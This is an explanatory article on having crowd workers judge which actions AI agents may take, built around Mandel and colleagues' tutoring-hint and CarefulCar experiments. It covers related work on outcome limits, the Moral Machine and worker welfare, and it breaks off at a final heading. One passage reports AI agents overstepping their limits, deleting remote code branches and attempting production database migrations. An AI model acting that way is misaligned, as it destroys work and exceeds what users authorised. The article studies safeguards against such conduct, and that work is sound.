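# Using crowd workers to specify safety constraints for AI agents

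## What a safety constraint is and why non-experts are asked to write it

A safety constraint for an AI agent is a test that determines which actions the agent may take in which situations. An agent is an AI system that chooses and carries out actions, whereas a plain chatbot only produces text. Specialists have usually written these constraints, but since about 2019 a small number of researchers have studied whether crowd workers could supply them instead. Projects recruit crowd workers through online platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk and pay them a little for each small task. The workers don't need to know anything about AI.

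One example is an AI tutor that helps children with maths word problems. When a child gets stuck and presses a button, the tutor picks one of about a hundred hints, each written by an educator for a particular difficulty. A hint about the six flying cats in a story doesn't help a child whose diagram already has a block of 6 for the cats, and a hint may even be false when shown with the wrong diagram. Someone therefore has to decide in which situations the tutor may show each hint.

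*Let's Keep It Safe* (Mandel, Best and colleagues, 2019) uses Riddle Books, an online game that teaches pupils in grades 3 to 5 to turn a story into a diagram. The game comes from the Center for Game Science at the University of Washington, and more than 350,000 people have played it. *Using the Crowd to Prevent Harmful AI Behavior* (Mandel, Best and colleagues, 2020), a longer paper by the same group, gives a typical problem: John has 6 apples and 4 grapes, and the child must find how many pieces of fruit he has. The child draws a block for the apples, a block for the grapes, and a bracket around both for the total.

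The game's original hints did not seem to help much, so the Center showed education experts diagrams on which children were stuck and asked for a hint for each. This produced roughly 100 hints. The Center planned to use reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from results which choice works best, to match hints to situations. There are about 540 diagrams after sorting by level and merging trivial variants, which makes some 54,000 combinations of hint and diagram. An earlier project had crowd workers write the hints as well, but those hints needed extensive expert filtering and revision. Mandel and colleagues therefore had educators write the hints and asked the crowd only where each one fits.

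### The formal problem

Mandel and colleagues use the standard terms of a Markov decision process, the usual mathematical model of decisions made in steps. A state s, from the set of states S, is the situation the agent is in when it chooses. In Riddle Books, the state is the level together with the child's diagram when she presses the button. An action a, from the set of actions A, is something the agent can do in that state, here showing a particular hint. Taking a in s leads to a new state s′ with probability T(s, a, s′), but no one needs to know T in this set-up. A state-action pair is one action considered in one state, and it is the smallest thing a worker can judge.

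The true constraint is a function C(s, a) that returns true if and only if taking action a in state s is not harmful. The agent has no access to C, but people can supply an estimate, Ĉ(s, a), and the agent takes only actions for which Ĉ(s, a) = true. The problem is the same however the agent chooses among the permitted actions.

"Harm" here includes more than injury. Teaching a child something false counts, and so does recommending a very violent film to a young viewer who would probably watch it. The term covers only harm caused by particular actions, though. A self-driving lorry may put professional drivers out of work, but no limit on its individual actions could prevent that. Mandel and colleagues assume that someone has already judged the task suitable for automation.

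The definitions carry over to the language-model agents of 2026, though the sets become far larger. *AutoSpec* (Ma, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) defines an action as a software tool together with its arguments, and counts the conversation so far as part of the state. This makes too many state-action pairs to list, unlike with hints and diagrams. But including the history in the state allows a constraint to rule out harmful sequences of actions. For example, reading a file of credentials may be harmless and calling an outside service may be routine, but calling the service after reading the file may leak the credentials. A constraint can forbid the call in any state whose history includes reading the file.

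An estimate Ĉ can allow a harmful action, which is a false positive, or forbid a harmless one, which is a false negative. (Some papers, *AutoSpec* among them, use "false positive" for a harmless action that a rule blocks, so one has to check before comparing figures.) Two ratios measure how well Ĉ does:

- precision = pairs marked safe that really are safe ÷ all pairs marked safe
- recall = pairs marked safe that really are safe ÷ all pairs that really are safe

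Mandel and colleagues put precision first because wrongly allowing a hint is worse than wrongly forbidding one. If Ĉ forbids a good hint, the tutor shows a different one, but if it allows a bad hint, a child may see it. With a learning agent, this becomes likely over time, because the agent finds out what works by trying the actions it is allowed. At 90% precision, one in ten permitted pairs is still harmful, and precision does not measure how often children reach the situations in those pairs.

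But a constraint that allows only one pair has 100% precision if that pair is safe, even though it leaves the agent with almost nothing to do. Mandel and colleagues therefore use the number of pairs marked safe as a secondary objective. This number is a rough substitute for recall, which is much harder to calculate because someone would have to check every pair the workers rejected to find out how many were safe.

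Something similar happened in Riddle Books. Mandel and colleagues report in the 2019 paper that the Center first tried the new hints under about the most cautious constraint possible, showing each hint only in the exact state for which an expert had written it. Precision must have been near perfect, but the constraint permitted only about 100 of the 54,000 pairs of hints and states, or under 0.2%. The system could show none of the new hints in at least 440 of the 540 states, and where a state had just one, it couldn't learn which hint worked best because it had no alternatives to compare. Results were poor, and Mandel and colleagues think this was probably because the system was over-constrained. They give no figures, and weak hints could also explain the poor results, so the trial doesn't prove that the constraint was the cause.

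The trial drew on knowledge that Mandel and colleagues state as their one formal assumption. For every action a′, it is possible to produce at least one state s′ in which the action is safe, written C(s′, a′) = true. They consider this a weak assumption because people usually design an action with some situation in mind. For example, a robot may have a gripper for a certain type of block, and each line in a telemarketing script has a point in the call where it would normally be used. They add that if nobody can find a state in which an action is safe, one wonders why the agent has that action at all.

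This assumption seems right for hints. It is less clear for an agent with access to a command line, where the model composes each command on the spot and nobody wrote it for a particular purpose. Even where the assumption holds, it gives the project one correct "yes" for every action, without extra expert time, but no correct "no". A worker who answers "yes" to everything would therefore agree with all of the known pairs, even though their answers would ruin precision.

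### Other ways to keep an agent from harm

With human judgements of single pairs, a learning agent does not have to try its actions to find out which ones do damage. Otherwise, it would discover that an action is harmful only after it had harmed a real child or passenger, and Mandel and colleagues point out that legal problems could follow as well.

Running the trials in a simulator avoids harming people, but the simulator has to be nearly perfect for behaviour that is safe in simulation to also be safe in the real world. Driving simulators exist and are useful. Training an AI tutor would require a simulated nine-year-old who misreads hints the way real children do, which is much harder to build than a simulated road.

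Projects therefore often fall back on rules that experts write by hand. The experts need to know both AI and the subject area, and they traditionally write in a specialised programming language such as LISP. Writing a general rule, one that covers any action in any state, requires understanding the entire space of states and actions, which Mandel and colleagues consider very challenging even for AI experts. The work is slow and error-prone, and it takes the experts away from improving the system.

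Researchers working on language-model agents have since run into the same difficulty of thinking of everything in advance. Ma and colleagues describe agents that ship with expert rules, such as a ban on any command containing "rm -rf /", an instruction to delete everything on a machine. Experts can read and audit these rules, but strict rules block legitimate work, lenient ones miss new dangers, and even well-judged rules go out of date as developers update the model, add tools and revise prompts. Updating the rules by hand takes more expert attention than is available. *U-Define* (2026), a study of a planning system in which users set their own hard and soft constraints, found that even domain experts relied on long lists of hard rules and struggled to recall and specify all the relevant ones.

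Another option is to train a classifier on examples of safe and unsafe behaviour and let it decide the rest. Mandel and colleagues reject this because a wrong prediction can lead to harm. But a wrong answer from a crowd worker can lead to harm in the same way, so the risk of harm alone is no reason to prefer workers. The worker has at least looked at the pair in question, though, whereas the classifier extrapolates from other pairs. Ma and colleagues object for a different reason: a neural classifier cannot explain why it flags something, which makes it hard to audit.

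Classifiers are in use despite both objections. In an engineering post of March 2026, Anthropic described an "auto mode" for its programming agent Claude Code, in which model-based classifiers approve or stop the agent's actions. The company keeps an internal log of cases where its agents did more than anyone had asked. In one, an agent misread an instruction and deleted remote branches of a code repository. In another, an agent attempted migrations against a production database. By August, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the classifier had become the default check on every tool call for customers on several plans. Such a classifier still needs people to supply a standard of what counts as harmful. It mainly applies their judgements to more actions, and does less to reduce the need for them.

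The most developed alternative puts limits on outcomes and leaves the actions alone. In 2019 Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, published in *Science*, started from the complaint that ordinary machine learning makes the user responsible for good behaviour. The usual algorithm looks for the solution θ that maximises some objective f(θ). A user who wants to rule out bad behaviour has to build that wish into f or into the set of allowed solutions, and doing so takes statistical knowledge that a doctor or a teacher does not have. Their framework shifts the burden to whoever designs the algorithm. The user supplies only a measure of undesirable behaviour, g, and a tolerated probability, δ. The designer must then deliver an algorithm whose returned solution θ satisfies

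Pr(g(θ) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ.

The probability is over the data the algorithm happens to learn from, so δ caps the chance that training produces a solution that breaks the user's limit. It does not measure the share of bad days under a solution that meets that limit.

Thomas and colleagues' regression algorithm meets the condition by splitting the data in two. It uses one part to find a promising candidate and the other to test, with standard statistical bounds, whether there is enough confidence that the candidate stays within the limit. If the test fails, the algorithm returns "No Solution Found". They call such algorithms Seldonian, after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*.

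For an agent that makes a sequence of decisions, the user's part can be very light. She looks at records of past behaviour and marks the ones in which something undesirable occurred. Scoring a marked record −1 and any other 0, and writing θ₀ for the policy already in use, the measure becomes

g(θ) = (average score under θ₀) − (average score under θ).

A value of zero or less means that the new policy does no worse than the old one on the user's own measure. The user has to recognise bad behaviour but doesn't need to know what causes it. Thomas and colleagues tried this on simulated patients with type 1 diabetes, where the agent adjusts the rule for how much insulin to inject before a meal. Over 200 trials, their algorithm never changed the treatment in a way that made low blood sugar more common. A standard algorithm often did, even though its objective penalised low blood sugar.

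This division of labour is attractive, and for some harms it works better than any constraint on pairs could. In another experiment, Thomas and colleagues predicted the university grades of 43,303 Brazilian students from their entrance exams. Standard methods tended to predict grades that were too high for men and too low for women. UMass' *AI Safety*, a plain-language account of the same work, puts the gap at about 0.3 points on a four-point scale. The Seldonian algorithms kept the gap within a specified limit of 0.05 points with a probability of about 95%. A worker looking at one prediction for one student could not have noticed the gap, because it exists only in the average.

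Limits on outcomes come too late for the tutor, though. The algorithm learns from records of what an earlier policy did, and those records do not include a hint that an educator wrote last week. Someone has to show the hint to children before the algorithm can learn its effects. Mandel and colleagues object that undesirable outcomes can occur while the system is learning what new actions do, and they conclude that the approach does not suit harms that must never happen. Thomas and colleagues claim only a high probability of avoiding undesirable behaviour, since an algorithm that needed certainty could never act. They also say that the framework does not deal with undesirable behaviour that the user never considered.

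An agent can also reach a good outcome through a bad action. *Teaching Social Behavior through Human Reinforcement for Ad hoc Teamwork* (2018) gives the example of an agent that ends up with a million dollars, a desirable state, by stealing it. In Riddle Books, a hint might tell a child something false and still get her through the level, so a measure of levels completed would count it as a success.

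### Why a crowd, and the case against

Mandel and colleagues give two reasons for asking non-experts as well as experts to judge an agent's actions before the agent takes them.

One reason to ask non-experts is that, although there are many experts in education, very few know how pupils behave in this particular game. There is also a lot of work. In a pilot study, crowd workers took up to about five and a half minutes to answer a batch of seven to nine questions. At that pace, a single pass over all 54,000 pairs would take between 550 and 700 hours, or three to four months of one person's full-time work. Every further hint adds another 540 pairs. The work does not obviously need an expert either. Mandel and colleagues observe that you don't have to be an event planner or a child psychologist to see that a band known for explicit lyrics is the wrong booking for a child's birthday party. They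 think judging a hint takes basic English and arithmetic.

The other reason concerns values. The small group of people who write constraints, mostly inside AI companies, may not see harm the way the wider public or the people harmed do. In the 2020 paper, Mandel and colleagues give this reason more weight, drawing on the "design justice" movement, which holds that members of a community are experts in their own experience and that designers should help them be heard.

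These reasons support recruiting different people. A shortage of experts is a reason to accept any careful reader, but the aim of reflecting the values of those affected is a reason to recruit teachers, parents and pupils. Strangers on Mechanical Turk have no special claim to speak for them. Riddle Books tests only the argument about the shortage of experts, because whether a hint fits a diagram is fairly clear-cut and depends little on values.

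One objection to using crowd workers is that lay people cannot judge the long-term safety of what an AI system does. Mandel and colleagues report this doubt from earlier AI research and call it legitimate. A worker may approve an action that looks harmless but leads to trouble several steps later. A worker may also miss how a complicated state bears on the action, and approve something that is immediately wrong. Only the first failure is about the long term, and it matters far more for a car than for a hint, which a worker can check against the diagram. The second can affect any task, including the hints. Experts' mistakes would do the same damage, so the objection holds only if crowd workers make appreciably more of them, which experiments would have to test.

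The direct evidence on that question is thin and comes largely from one research group. The 2019 and 2020 papers both come from Travis Mandel's group at the University of Hawai'i at Hilo and report the same four Riddle Books experiments with the same numbers, so they are not independent confirmations of each other. The 2020 paper adds one further study, on a simple driving game. Many of the samples are small, as Mandel and colleagues acknowledge, and the first author decided which of the workers' "yes" answers were correct, though without knowing which version of the task each answer came from. Related work covers different tasks. In the Moral Machine, a far larger survey, people chose between two harmful actions for a self-driving car. Another task is to watch an agent and block its bad actions as they occur.

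More recent studies, which let ordinary users set limits for language-model agents, are closer to having crowd workers specify safety constraints, but they too are small or use participants who aren't crowd workers. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) had 16 people write a constraint in plain language and then use a live agent with the constraint in force. They were recruited through departmental mailing lists and LinkedIn, and 13 already used AI agents at least once a week.

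## Choosing which decisions to give the crowd and whom to recruit

Some judgements about an agent's actions take effort but have a clear answer, while others are easy to understand but contested. Mandel and colleagues count Riddle Books among the clear-cut cases and put the Moral Machine, the survey about self-driving cars, at the opposite extreme. To judge a hint in Riddle Books, a worker has to read the story, work out what each block in the diagram stands for, and compare the hint with both. Many workers get this wrong, but two who do it carefully will nearly always agree. In the Moral Machine, anyone can see at once what is at stake when a car must kill either its passengers or some pedestrians, but people who fully understand the choice still disagree about it.

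This difference affects whom a project should recruit. Workers misjudge hints through haste or misunderstanding, which a project can reduce with better instructions and screening, so it matters little who the workers are. But even careful workers can disagree about whom a car should spare, so the result depends on whom the project asks. Mandel and colleagues therefore consider Mechanical Turk workers a convenient source of clear-cut judgements, but think it vital that the people who judge controversial cases include real stakeholders, such as teachers, parents, alumni and community leaders.

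A single agent can face both sorts of decision. Hardly anyone would want a recommender to offer an extremely violent film to a small child, but parents differ about a war film and a twelve-year-old. The subject also matters. Mandel and colleagues point out that mathematics is unusually settled, whereas a nutrition tutor might have to accept a small chance of teaching something incorrect because the science keeps changing. A project could sort its cases by having several people judge the same sample of state-action pairs and then discuss their disagreements. If pointing out a detail in the diagram resolves a disagreement, the case was clear-cut. A disagreement that remains after everyone accepts the same facts is probably about values, and more workers from the same pool won't settle it.

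### The Moral Machine

The best-known attempt to ask a crowd about contested harm is the Moral Machine, an online survey launched in 2016. Each scenario showed a driverless car in an unavoidable accident, and the participant chose who would live. The passengers and pedestrians differed in gender, age, fitness and species, according to Inside Science. *The Moral Machine experiment* (2018), by Edmond Awad and colleagues in *Nature*, reports 40 million decisions in ten languages from 233 countries and territories. PBS's *In a crash, should self-driving cars save passengers or pedestrians?* (2018) reports more than two million participants.

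Participants widely preferred to save a person over an animal, and most would spare law-abiding bystanders before pedestrians who might be jaywalking. But Awad and colleagues also found three major clusters of countries with different preferences, and the differences correlated with those countries' institutions and cultural traits. A carmaker that wanted to follow the survey's 40 million answers would still have to decide whether to use one worldwide average or a separate rule for each region.

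The sample, though large, was also uneven. The participants were volunteers, so nobody had chosen them to represent the people who will share the road with such cars. MIT News reports that 130 countries each supplied at least 100 responses, so about a hundred countries and territories supplied fewer.

Even with perfectly representative respondents, the Moral Machine would not produce a constraint in the sense used here. In each dilemma both available actions kill someone, so C(s, a) is false for both and a constraint would forbid both. The answers only rank the harms. A car may need such a ranking once no harmless action is left, but a constraint is meant to keep the car out of that situation.

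Critics concentrated on the survey's scenarios. Mandel and colleagues cite the roboticist Rodney Brooks and the writer Ian Bogost among those who found them unlike anything a self-driving car is likely to meet. In *Crowdsourcing Moral Machines* (2020), the survey's creators, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, concede that real accidents involve more than two possible actions and many factors that the dilemmas leave out. They argue that realistic crashes would make it hard to separate the effects of those factors or to draw general conclusions. Brendan Dixon, writing in Mind Matters (2020), called this an "E for Effort" fallacy, arguing that the difficulty of the real problem does not justify using a fictional one.

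The reply is a good one for a study of what people value, because finding out whether a victim's age matters to them requires varying the age and holding everything else fixed. It is weaker for anyone who wants to use the answers to program a car. Mandel and colleagues observe that the scenarios remove uncertainty, which is a large part of how people make decisions. A participant who would spare the pedestrians when their deaths are certain might choose differently if the pedestrians had a fair chance of jumping clear. Mandel and colleagues also cite a study by Bert Huang in the *Columbia Law Review*, which found that people's views of whether an AI system had behaved morally depended greatly on what they believed the law to be.

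Mandel and colleagues also worry about power. Whoever writes the scenarios decides which features of an accident people get to weigh, and a company can then claim that "society" took part even if the public's involvement was only token. They object to treating simplified choices as a direct substitute for the decisions people would make in the real situation. They accept simplified experiments, which psychologists and economists have long used, and ran one themselves with their driving game.

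Riddle Books reduced its designers' influence by choosing cases at random. Its server picked a random diagram from the recorded play of thousands of pupils and paired it with a random hint, so nobody could select cases that made a particular answer look natural. The designers still had some influence because they worded the question and decided which diagrams counted as the same state.

### Asking the public about contested uses of AI

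Later researchers chose their survey participants more deliberately. In *Particip-AI* (2024), Mun, Jiang and colleagues asked lay people which uses of AI should be developed. They recruited 300 people in the United States through the platform Prolific, 30 from each of ten groups defined by ethnicity and age, with equal numbers of men and women, and 295 responded. Participants thought up a use for AI, described the good and the harm it might do, described what would follow if nobody ever built it, and then said whether developers should go ahead. The consequences they expected from *not* building it predicted their verdicts better than those they expected from building it.

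Recruiting equal groups of 30 ensures that small minorities are heard, but the average answer then doesn't represent the country's average opinion. Researchers who want to know what the majority thinks have to weight each group by its share of the population. If they want to know whether an action would harm a particular minority, they should look at that group's answers separately, because those answers would have little effect on a weighted average.

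*Why (Not) Use AI?* (Mun, Au Yeong et al., 2025) asked 197 people about ten fixed uses of AI, five that would replace a human job and five in personal health. "Should be developed" counted as 1 and "should not" as −1, so an average score of m means that a share of (1 + m) ÷ 2 said yes. The health uses averaged 0.68, or 84% in favour, and the job-replacing uses 0.18, or 59%. An AI that teaches elementary school pupils scored −0.24, or about 38% in favour. Acceptance was lower among participants who were not men and among those who knew more about AI ethics. A pool with too many men would therefore probably have been more permissive.

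Neither survey changed the rules of any AI system. Participants also judged whether whole applications should exist, a question that comes before any about constraints and that Mandel and colleagues treat as already decided. Given the result for AI teachers, workers might agree on every hint in Riddle Books while most of them would rather not have an AI teaching children at all. A form that covers only whether a hint fits gives them no way to say so.

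The public also usually gives its views at a different level from the one an agent needs. Mun, Jiang and colleagues observe that earlier projects mostly asked people either to label individual outputs or to discuss broad principles, for instance in citizens' juries. A principle such as "respect people's grief" is little help in deciding whether a certain advertisement may appear on a certain page. Someone has to translate it into judgements of state-action pairs, and if the developers do that alone, they regain much of the influence that the exercise was supposed to give the public.

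Mandel and colleagues wrote in 2020 that nobody yet knew how to use a crowd well when the task is complex and the harm is abstract, contested or personal. Their example was deciding when to reopen an economy during a pandemic, which takes medical and economic knowledge and a view on how to weigh lost income against lost lives. They wanted doctors, business owners and lay people to take part. Such a group may still disagree, and settling the disagreement by vote would overrule some of its members.

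Personal harms are easier in one respect, because a user who alone bears the risk can set the limit. Participants in *Options, Not Clicks* did this for an agent they then used themselves. This approach no longer works once the agent sends messages to other people or handles their data.

### Leaving the writing to experts

Even a clear-cut task may have parts that are too hard for a crowd. In a 2016 study by Yvonne Chen, Travis Mandel and two colleagues, experts had to heavily revise hints written by crowd workers, so Mandel and colleagues later had educators write the hints.

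To write a hint, an author has to guess why the child is stuck and find words that help without giving the answer away. Deciding whether a finished hint matches a diagram requires neither. A badly written hint also affects every state where it appears, while a wrong judgement about a match affects only one.

The arrangement relies on an expert writing the actions in advance. When an agent composes its own e-mails or commands, no one has checked them for errors, so a worker would have to judge whether the content is correct as well as whether it suits the situation. Such a project could let workers judge simpler questions, such as whether a message is going to the wrong person, and leave technical content to specialists.

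### Recruitment, pay and limits on each worker

Mandel and colleagues timed each task in a small pilot study, then set workers' pay to aim for an hourly wage they considered reasonable. The amounts below exclude Amazon's fees, and the hourly rates are calculated from the other two figures.

| Task | Pay per HIT | Time in pilot | Hourly rate | Most HITs per worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving game | $0.90 plus any bonus | 5.35 minutes | about $10.10 | 1 |
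| Judging hints one at a time | $0.93 | about 5.5 minutes | about $10.15 | 5 |
| Writing rules for hints | $3.62 | about 21.5 minutes | about $10.10 | 3 |

The 5.5 minutes came from one of the most demanding versions of the hint task, so workers who got a simpler version probably earned more per hour. Mun and colleagues paid similar rates on Prolific, $9.67 an hour in the 2024 survey and $12 in the 2025 one. These rates no longer look generous, given that a worker interviewed in 2025 had done tasks for $12.50 an hour, close to the minimum wage in several American states.

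A HIT for judging hints normally had seven questions. Even if every question covered a new pair, judging all 54,000 pairs once would take about 7,700 HITs and cost roughly $7,200. If each worker completed five HITs, this would require more than 1,500 workers. Each hint that an educator added later would cost about $72 more and require at least 16 workers. These costs are small for a company, but they cover only one opinion per pair.

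Mandel and colleagues set the five-HIT limit so that a few very active workers would not dominate the results. Under it, a worker could answer at most 34 questions after the tutorial. The limit does much less when workers write rules, because one rule can cover hundreds of states. In the rule-writing experiment, seven workers accounted for all 1,246 pairs marked safe that remained after screening. A project that collects rules should therefore limit how many pairs each person can decide, as well as how many HITs they can do.

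At first, workers needed only one completed task and an approval rate of at least 98%, meaning that earlier clients had accepted nearly all of their work. By the fourth experiment, a pilot had produced much worse answers than before, and Mandel and colleagues suspected bots. They then required 1,000 completed tasks and a location in the United States, Canada or Singapore.

Quality in the main experiment was still lower than in earlier rounds, and the researchers suspected that some bots had got through. An approval record shows that past clients paid, which is weak evidence that a worker reads carefully. Workers with spotless records may now also pass the question to a chatbot. A location requirement excludes most of the world, which is a drawback when the questions involve values but matters little for arithmetic hints written in English.

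Pay and task length also affect who takes part. Mechanical Turk offered no way for software to set each worker's pay, so Mandel and colleagues had to advertise the short and long tasks separately, which let workers choose between them. The case-by-case HITs were finished in a little over an hour and the rule-writing HITs in about 22 hours. Workers who wanted something simple probably avoided writing rules. Mandel and colleagues did not mind this, because they would rather unsure workers declined than have to filter out bad rules afterwards. For a contested question, this self-selection would be a defect, since people with the time and confidence for a long task may hold different views from those without.

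Mandel and colleagues would keep the screening questions as a quality check even when recruiting teachers or parents. They expect these groups to have more relevant skills than crowd workers, but trained people also get tired and stop paying attention.

### Workers who have to look at harmful material

Giving hints about apples and grapes doesn't upset workers, but work on other agents would expose them to distressing material. Mandel and colleagues suggest using their method for online advertising, prompted by the case of a mother who kept seeing advertisements for things like pushchairs after her baby was stillborn. Moderators and other stakeholders would look at real users' recent posts and judge whether a particular advertisement may appear next to them. Someone who has lost a child might be the best judge of such a case, but would also be most at risk of distress from reviewing hundreds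 of them in a morning.

The people who design such tasks have little to guide them. In *Locating Risk* (Qian, Shaw and colleagues, 2025), 23 task designers, 16 from industry and 7 from universities, described how they told crowd workers about upsetting content. They relied mostly on their own sense of what workers could bear. One assumed that crowd workers were used to the worst of the internet, while another reviewed the material with a team to agree on a threshold. Some wrote explicit warnings, and others thought that an honest task description or a keyword such as "toxicity" was enough. One designer received a message from a worker who said that a task had given him post-traumatic stress disorder.

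Poor warnings may also damage the data. One designer noticed more short and vague answers after failing to warn workers properly. This is one person's impression, but a constraint project has reason to take it seriously, because a worker who wants to get past a picture quickly is unlikely to think hard before pressing "yes".

In *Worker Discretion Advised*, Qian, Yang and colleagues (2025) held hour-long individual design sessions with 15 task designers, 11 workers and 3 representatives of crowdsourcing platforms. Several designers feared that a detailed warning would drive workers away. Many workers wanted that detail to help them decide, though some cared more about the pay. One platform representative proposed stating the odds, such as a 1 in 100 chance of seeing a certain type of content. A project that draws its state-action pairs from logged data could often estimate these odds from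 a sample.

Warnings and filters change who answers. If people who find violence distressing opt out, those who remain may be more tolerant of it and mark more actions safe. Long exposure could have the same effect, since some workers said they had grown used to disturbing material. Neither study measured whether this alters people's judgements, but the possibility is a reason to spread upsetting cases over many workers and to compare newcomers' answers with those of veterans. These aims are still less important than keeping distressing content from workers who have asked not to see it. A project that needs the views of an affected group can ask the group's members for general limits without having them look at one case after another.

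Higher pay is harder to get right. Some workers asked for $30 to $50, well above their previous pay, and one platform already recommended higher rates because of the mental strain. Some designers objected that extra money would tempt people to accept material that harms them. One suggested paying more without announcing it, which would avoid the temptation but also keep workers from knowing what the job is worth.

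There was more agreement about letting people stop. One worker had found parts of a task far too sensitive but saw no option except to finish it. Others wanted at least part of the fee if they left because the content upset them, and one designer was willing to pay it, since the unfinished work would still be useful. In the earlier interviews, by contrast, a designer who told workers they could leave at any time "without negative effects" also said they would forfeit their pay. A constraint project can be more generous. If it forbids by default any pair that lacks an adequate judgement, a skipped question leaves the agent with one fewer action and puts nobody at risk.

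## Deciding how far ahead a worker should look for harm

A worker judges one action in one state, but an agent acts many times in a row, so anyone who answers the question "Is this action harmful?" has to decide how far ahead to look. Mandel and colleagues set out three readings of the question in their 2020 paper:

- Immediate: C(s, a) is false if and only if harm comes directly after the agent takes action a in state s.
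- Next action: C(s, a) is false if and only if harm comes before the agent reaches another state in which it has more than one action to choose from.
- Long term: C(s, a) is false if and only if harm comes on every possible course of later states and actions.

Their example is a self-driving car that stops suddenly on a motorway. Stopping may save it from hitting an obstacle, but seconds later the cars behind will run into it, whatever it does next. The immediate reading permits the stop because nothing has hit the car yet. The next-action reading also permits it if the car still has a choice to make before the impact, such as which way to swerve. Only the long-term reading forbids it. If driving on would also end in a crash, the long-term reading forbids that too, leaving the car with no permitted action. The mistake then came earlier, perhaps in driving too fast to stop gently, which a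 long-term constraint should have ruled out.

An agent that knows the transition function T, and so knows where each action leads, can make up for workers' short-sighted answers. If stopping leads to a state in which workers have marked every action harmful, the agent can treat stopping as harmful too. Mandel and colleagues point out that all three readings are then equivalent in practice. But most real agents don't know T. Such an agent stops because an immediate constraint permits it, and only then discovers that it has no safe action left.

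Long-term judgements protect even an agent that knows nothing about T. If the judgements are right and outcomes don't depend on chance, every permitted action leads to a state with at least one more permitted action. This also requires someone to have judged the actions in that next state. If a project forbids every unjudged state-action pair, a car could run out of permitted actions just because nobody had judged the ones available. Unlike a tutor, which can show no hint when none is permitted, a car at speed can't simply do nothing.

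If people tended to consider only immediate harm, a project would have to ask them about sequences of actions. In Riddle Books, for example, adding a second hint to each of the 54,000 pairs would produce about 5.4 million questions and raise the cost of a single pass from $7,200 to roughly $720,000.

Saunders, Sastry and colleagues had earlier avoided the problem in *Trial without Error* (2017) by using only catastrophes that an overseer could stop at the last moment. Two of them watched an agent play Atari games and blocked its bad actions. In Pong, a table-tennis game, a paddle can turn back just before it enters a forbidden zone. But a player about to lose a point often can't save it, because the decisive error came hundreds of frames earlier. Preventing such "non-local" catastrophes takes a much better understanding of the game.

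### The CarefulCar experiment

To find out how far ahead crowd workers look, Mandel and colleagues built a small video game called CarefulCar. The player steers a self-driving car through a grid of roads towards a goal. Roadblocks destroy the car, one-way roads carry it along without giving the player a choice, and ice patches spin it in a random direction. The car keeps moving if the player presses nothing, and it reverses by itself when it hits a wall. This avoids a problem with many games, which freeze until the player presses a key and so leave it unclear whether waiting counts as a safe action.

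Workers played three practice levels, which introduced the basic controls, the one-way roads and the ice. They then saw eight situations, each with a proposed direction, and said whether it was safe for the car to go that way.

The experiment also varied who would suffer from a wrong answer. People might reason well about harm to themselves and less well about harm to strangers or machines, so Mandel and colleagues randomly assigned each of the 299 workers to one of three conditions. They based the conditions on the philosopher Peter Singer's distinction between egoists, people who care about their own group, and people who care about everyone.

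In the own-bonus condition (104 workers), a worker expected a bonus of 20 cents, gained 1 cent for each safe move marked safe and lost 5 cents for each unsafe move marked safe. Answering "no" left the bonus unchanged. In the next-worker condition (87 workers), participants received a guaranteed 20 cents and were told that their answers would change the next worker's bonus in the same way. This was untrue, because the researchers thought it unfair to fine one person for another's mistakes, and they explained the deception afterwards. In the last condition (108 workers), only the fictitious car was at stake.

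The table gives the answer that each reading predicts, followed by the share of workers in each condition who said the move was safe.

| Proposed move | Immediate | Next action | Long term | Own bonus | Next worker's bonus | Fictitious car |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Straight into a roadblock | No | No | No | 4% | 2% | 5% |
| 2. Away from the goal, no roadblocks near | Yes | Yes | Yes | 94% | 91% | 94% |
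| 3. Onto a long one-way road that ends in a roadblock | Yes | No | No | 1% | 1% | 2% |
| 4. Onto a one-way road to a square where every exit hits a roadblock | Yes | Yes | No | 3% | 6% | 5% |
| 5. Onto a one-way road to a square with two roadblocks and one road to safety | Yes | Yes | Yes | 90% | 93% | 93% |
| 6. As in 5, but the remaining road leads to a square where every exit hits a roadblock | Yes | Yes | No | 40% | 51% | 42% |
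| 7. Onto ice, with a 25% chance of a crash | Yes | Unclear | Unclear | 25% | 39% | 31% |
| 8. Onto a chain of four ice patches, with a 1.2% chance of a crash | Yes | Unclear | Unclear | 38% | 46% | 45% |

Between 40% and 45% of workers in each condition matched the long-term reading exactly. Only 1% to 5% matched the next-action reading, and nobody matched the immediate one. A worker who tossed a coin for each of the six questions with a definite long-term answer would match that reading one time in 64, or 1.6%, so workers matched it far more often than chance would predict.

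More than 90% of the workers approved the move away from the goal, so they weren't simply saying "no" to be careful, and they could tell an unhelpful move from an unsafe one. A constraint needs this distinction because the agent can find out for itself which harmless actions are useful.

Who stood to lose made little difference, as Mandel and colleagues had predicted. But the test of self-interest was weak. A mistake cost 5 cents, and Mechanical Turk workers already have a reason to do well because clients can reject their work.

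### How far the workers could follow a chain

Many workers did not look far enough ahead on question 6. It starts like question 5, with a one-way road to a square that has a single way out, and differs only in where that way out leads. Over 90% of workers correctly approved the move in question 5, but 40% to 51% wrongly approved the one in question 6, so roughly half noticed the difference. The trap in question 4 is one decision closer, and no more than 6% missed it.

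Mandel and colleagues suggest that the longer chain was mentally taxing, and that the unfamiliar game may have added to the disagreement. They found no significant difference between the conditions on this question (p = 0.31). The share who approved the move was below half in the own-bonus and fictitious-car conditions, though the one-tailed tests were only just significant (p = 0.03 and p = 0.05).

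In every condition, 54% or 55% of workers matched none of the three readings exactly. Question 6 accounts for most of these mismatches, which makes them less worrying. In the own-bonus condition, 56% of workers failed to match the long-term reading, including the 40% who approved the move in question 6. Many workers probably looked past one decision but stopped before the next. None of the three readings describes such a person, who tries to think long term but runs out of patience or memory.

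These errors are all false positives, the worst kind of error for a constraint. Adding one decision to the chain raised the error rate from about 5% to over 40%. Two questions are too few to establish a trend, but nothing in the experiment suggests that workers would cope with chains of five or ten decisions.

Software could easily answer question 6 if it had the map. It would need workers only to judge which moves immediately hit a roadblock, and could trace each road backwards from there. A project with reliable records of where actions lead should therefore let a program follow long chains of actions, and save the workers for steps whose results no one has recorded.

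### When harm is only possible

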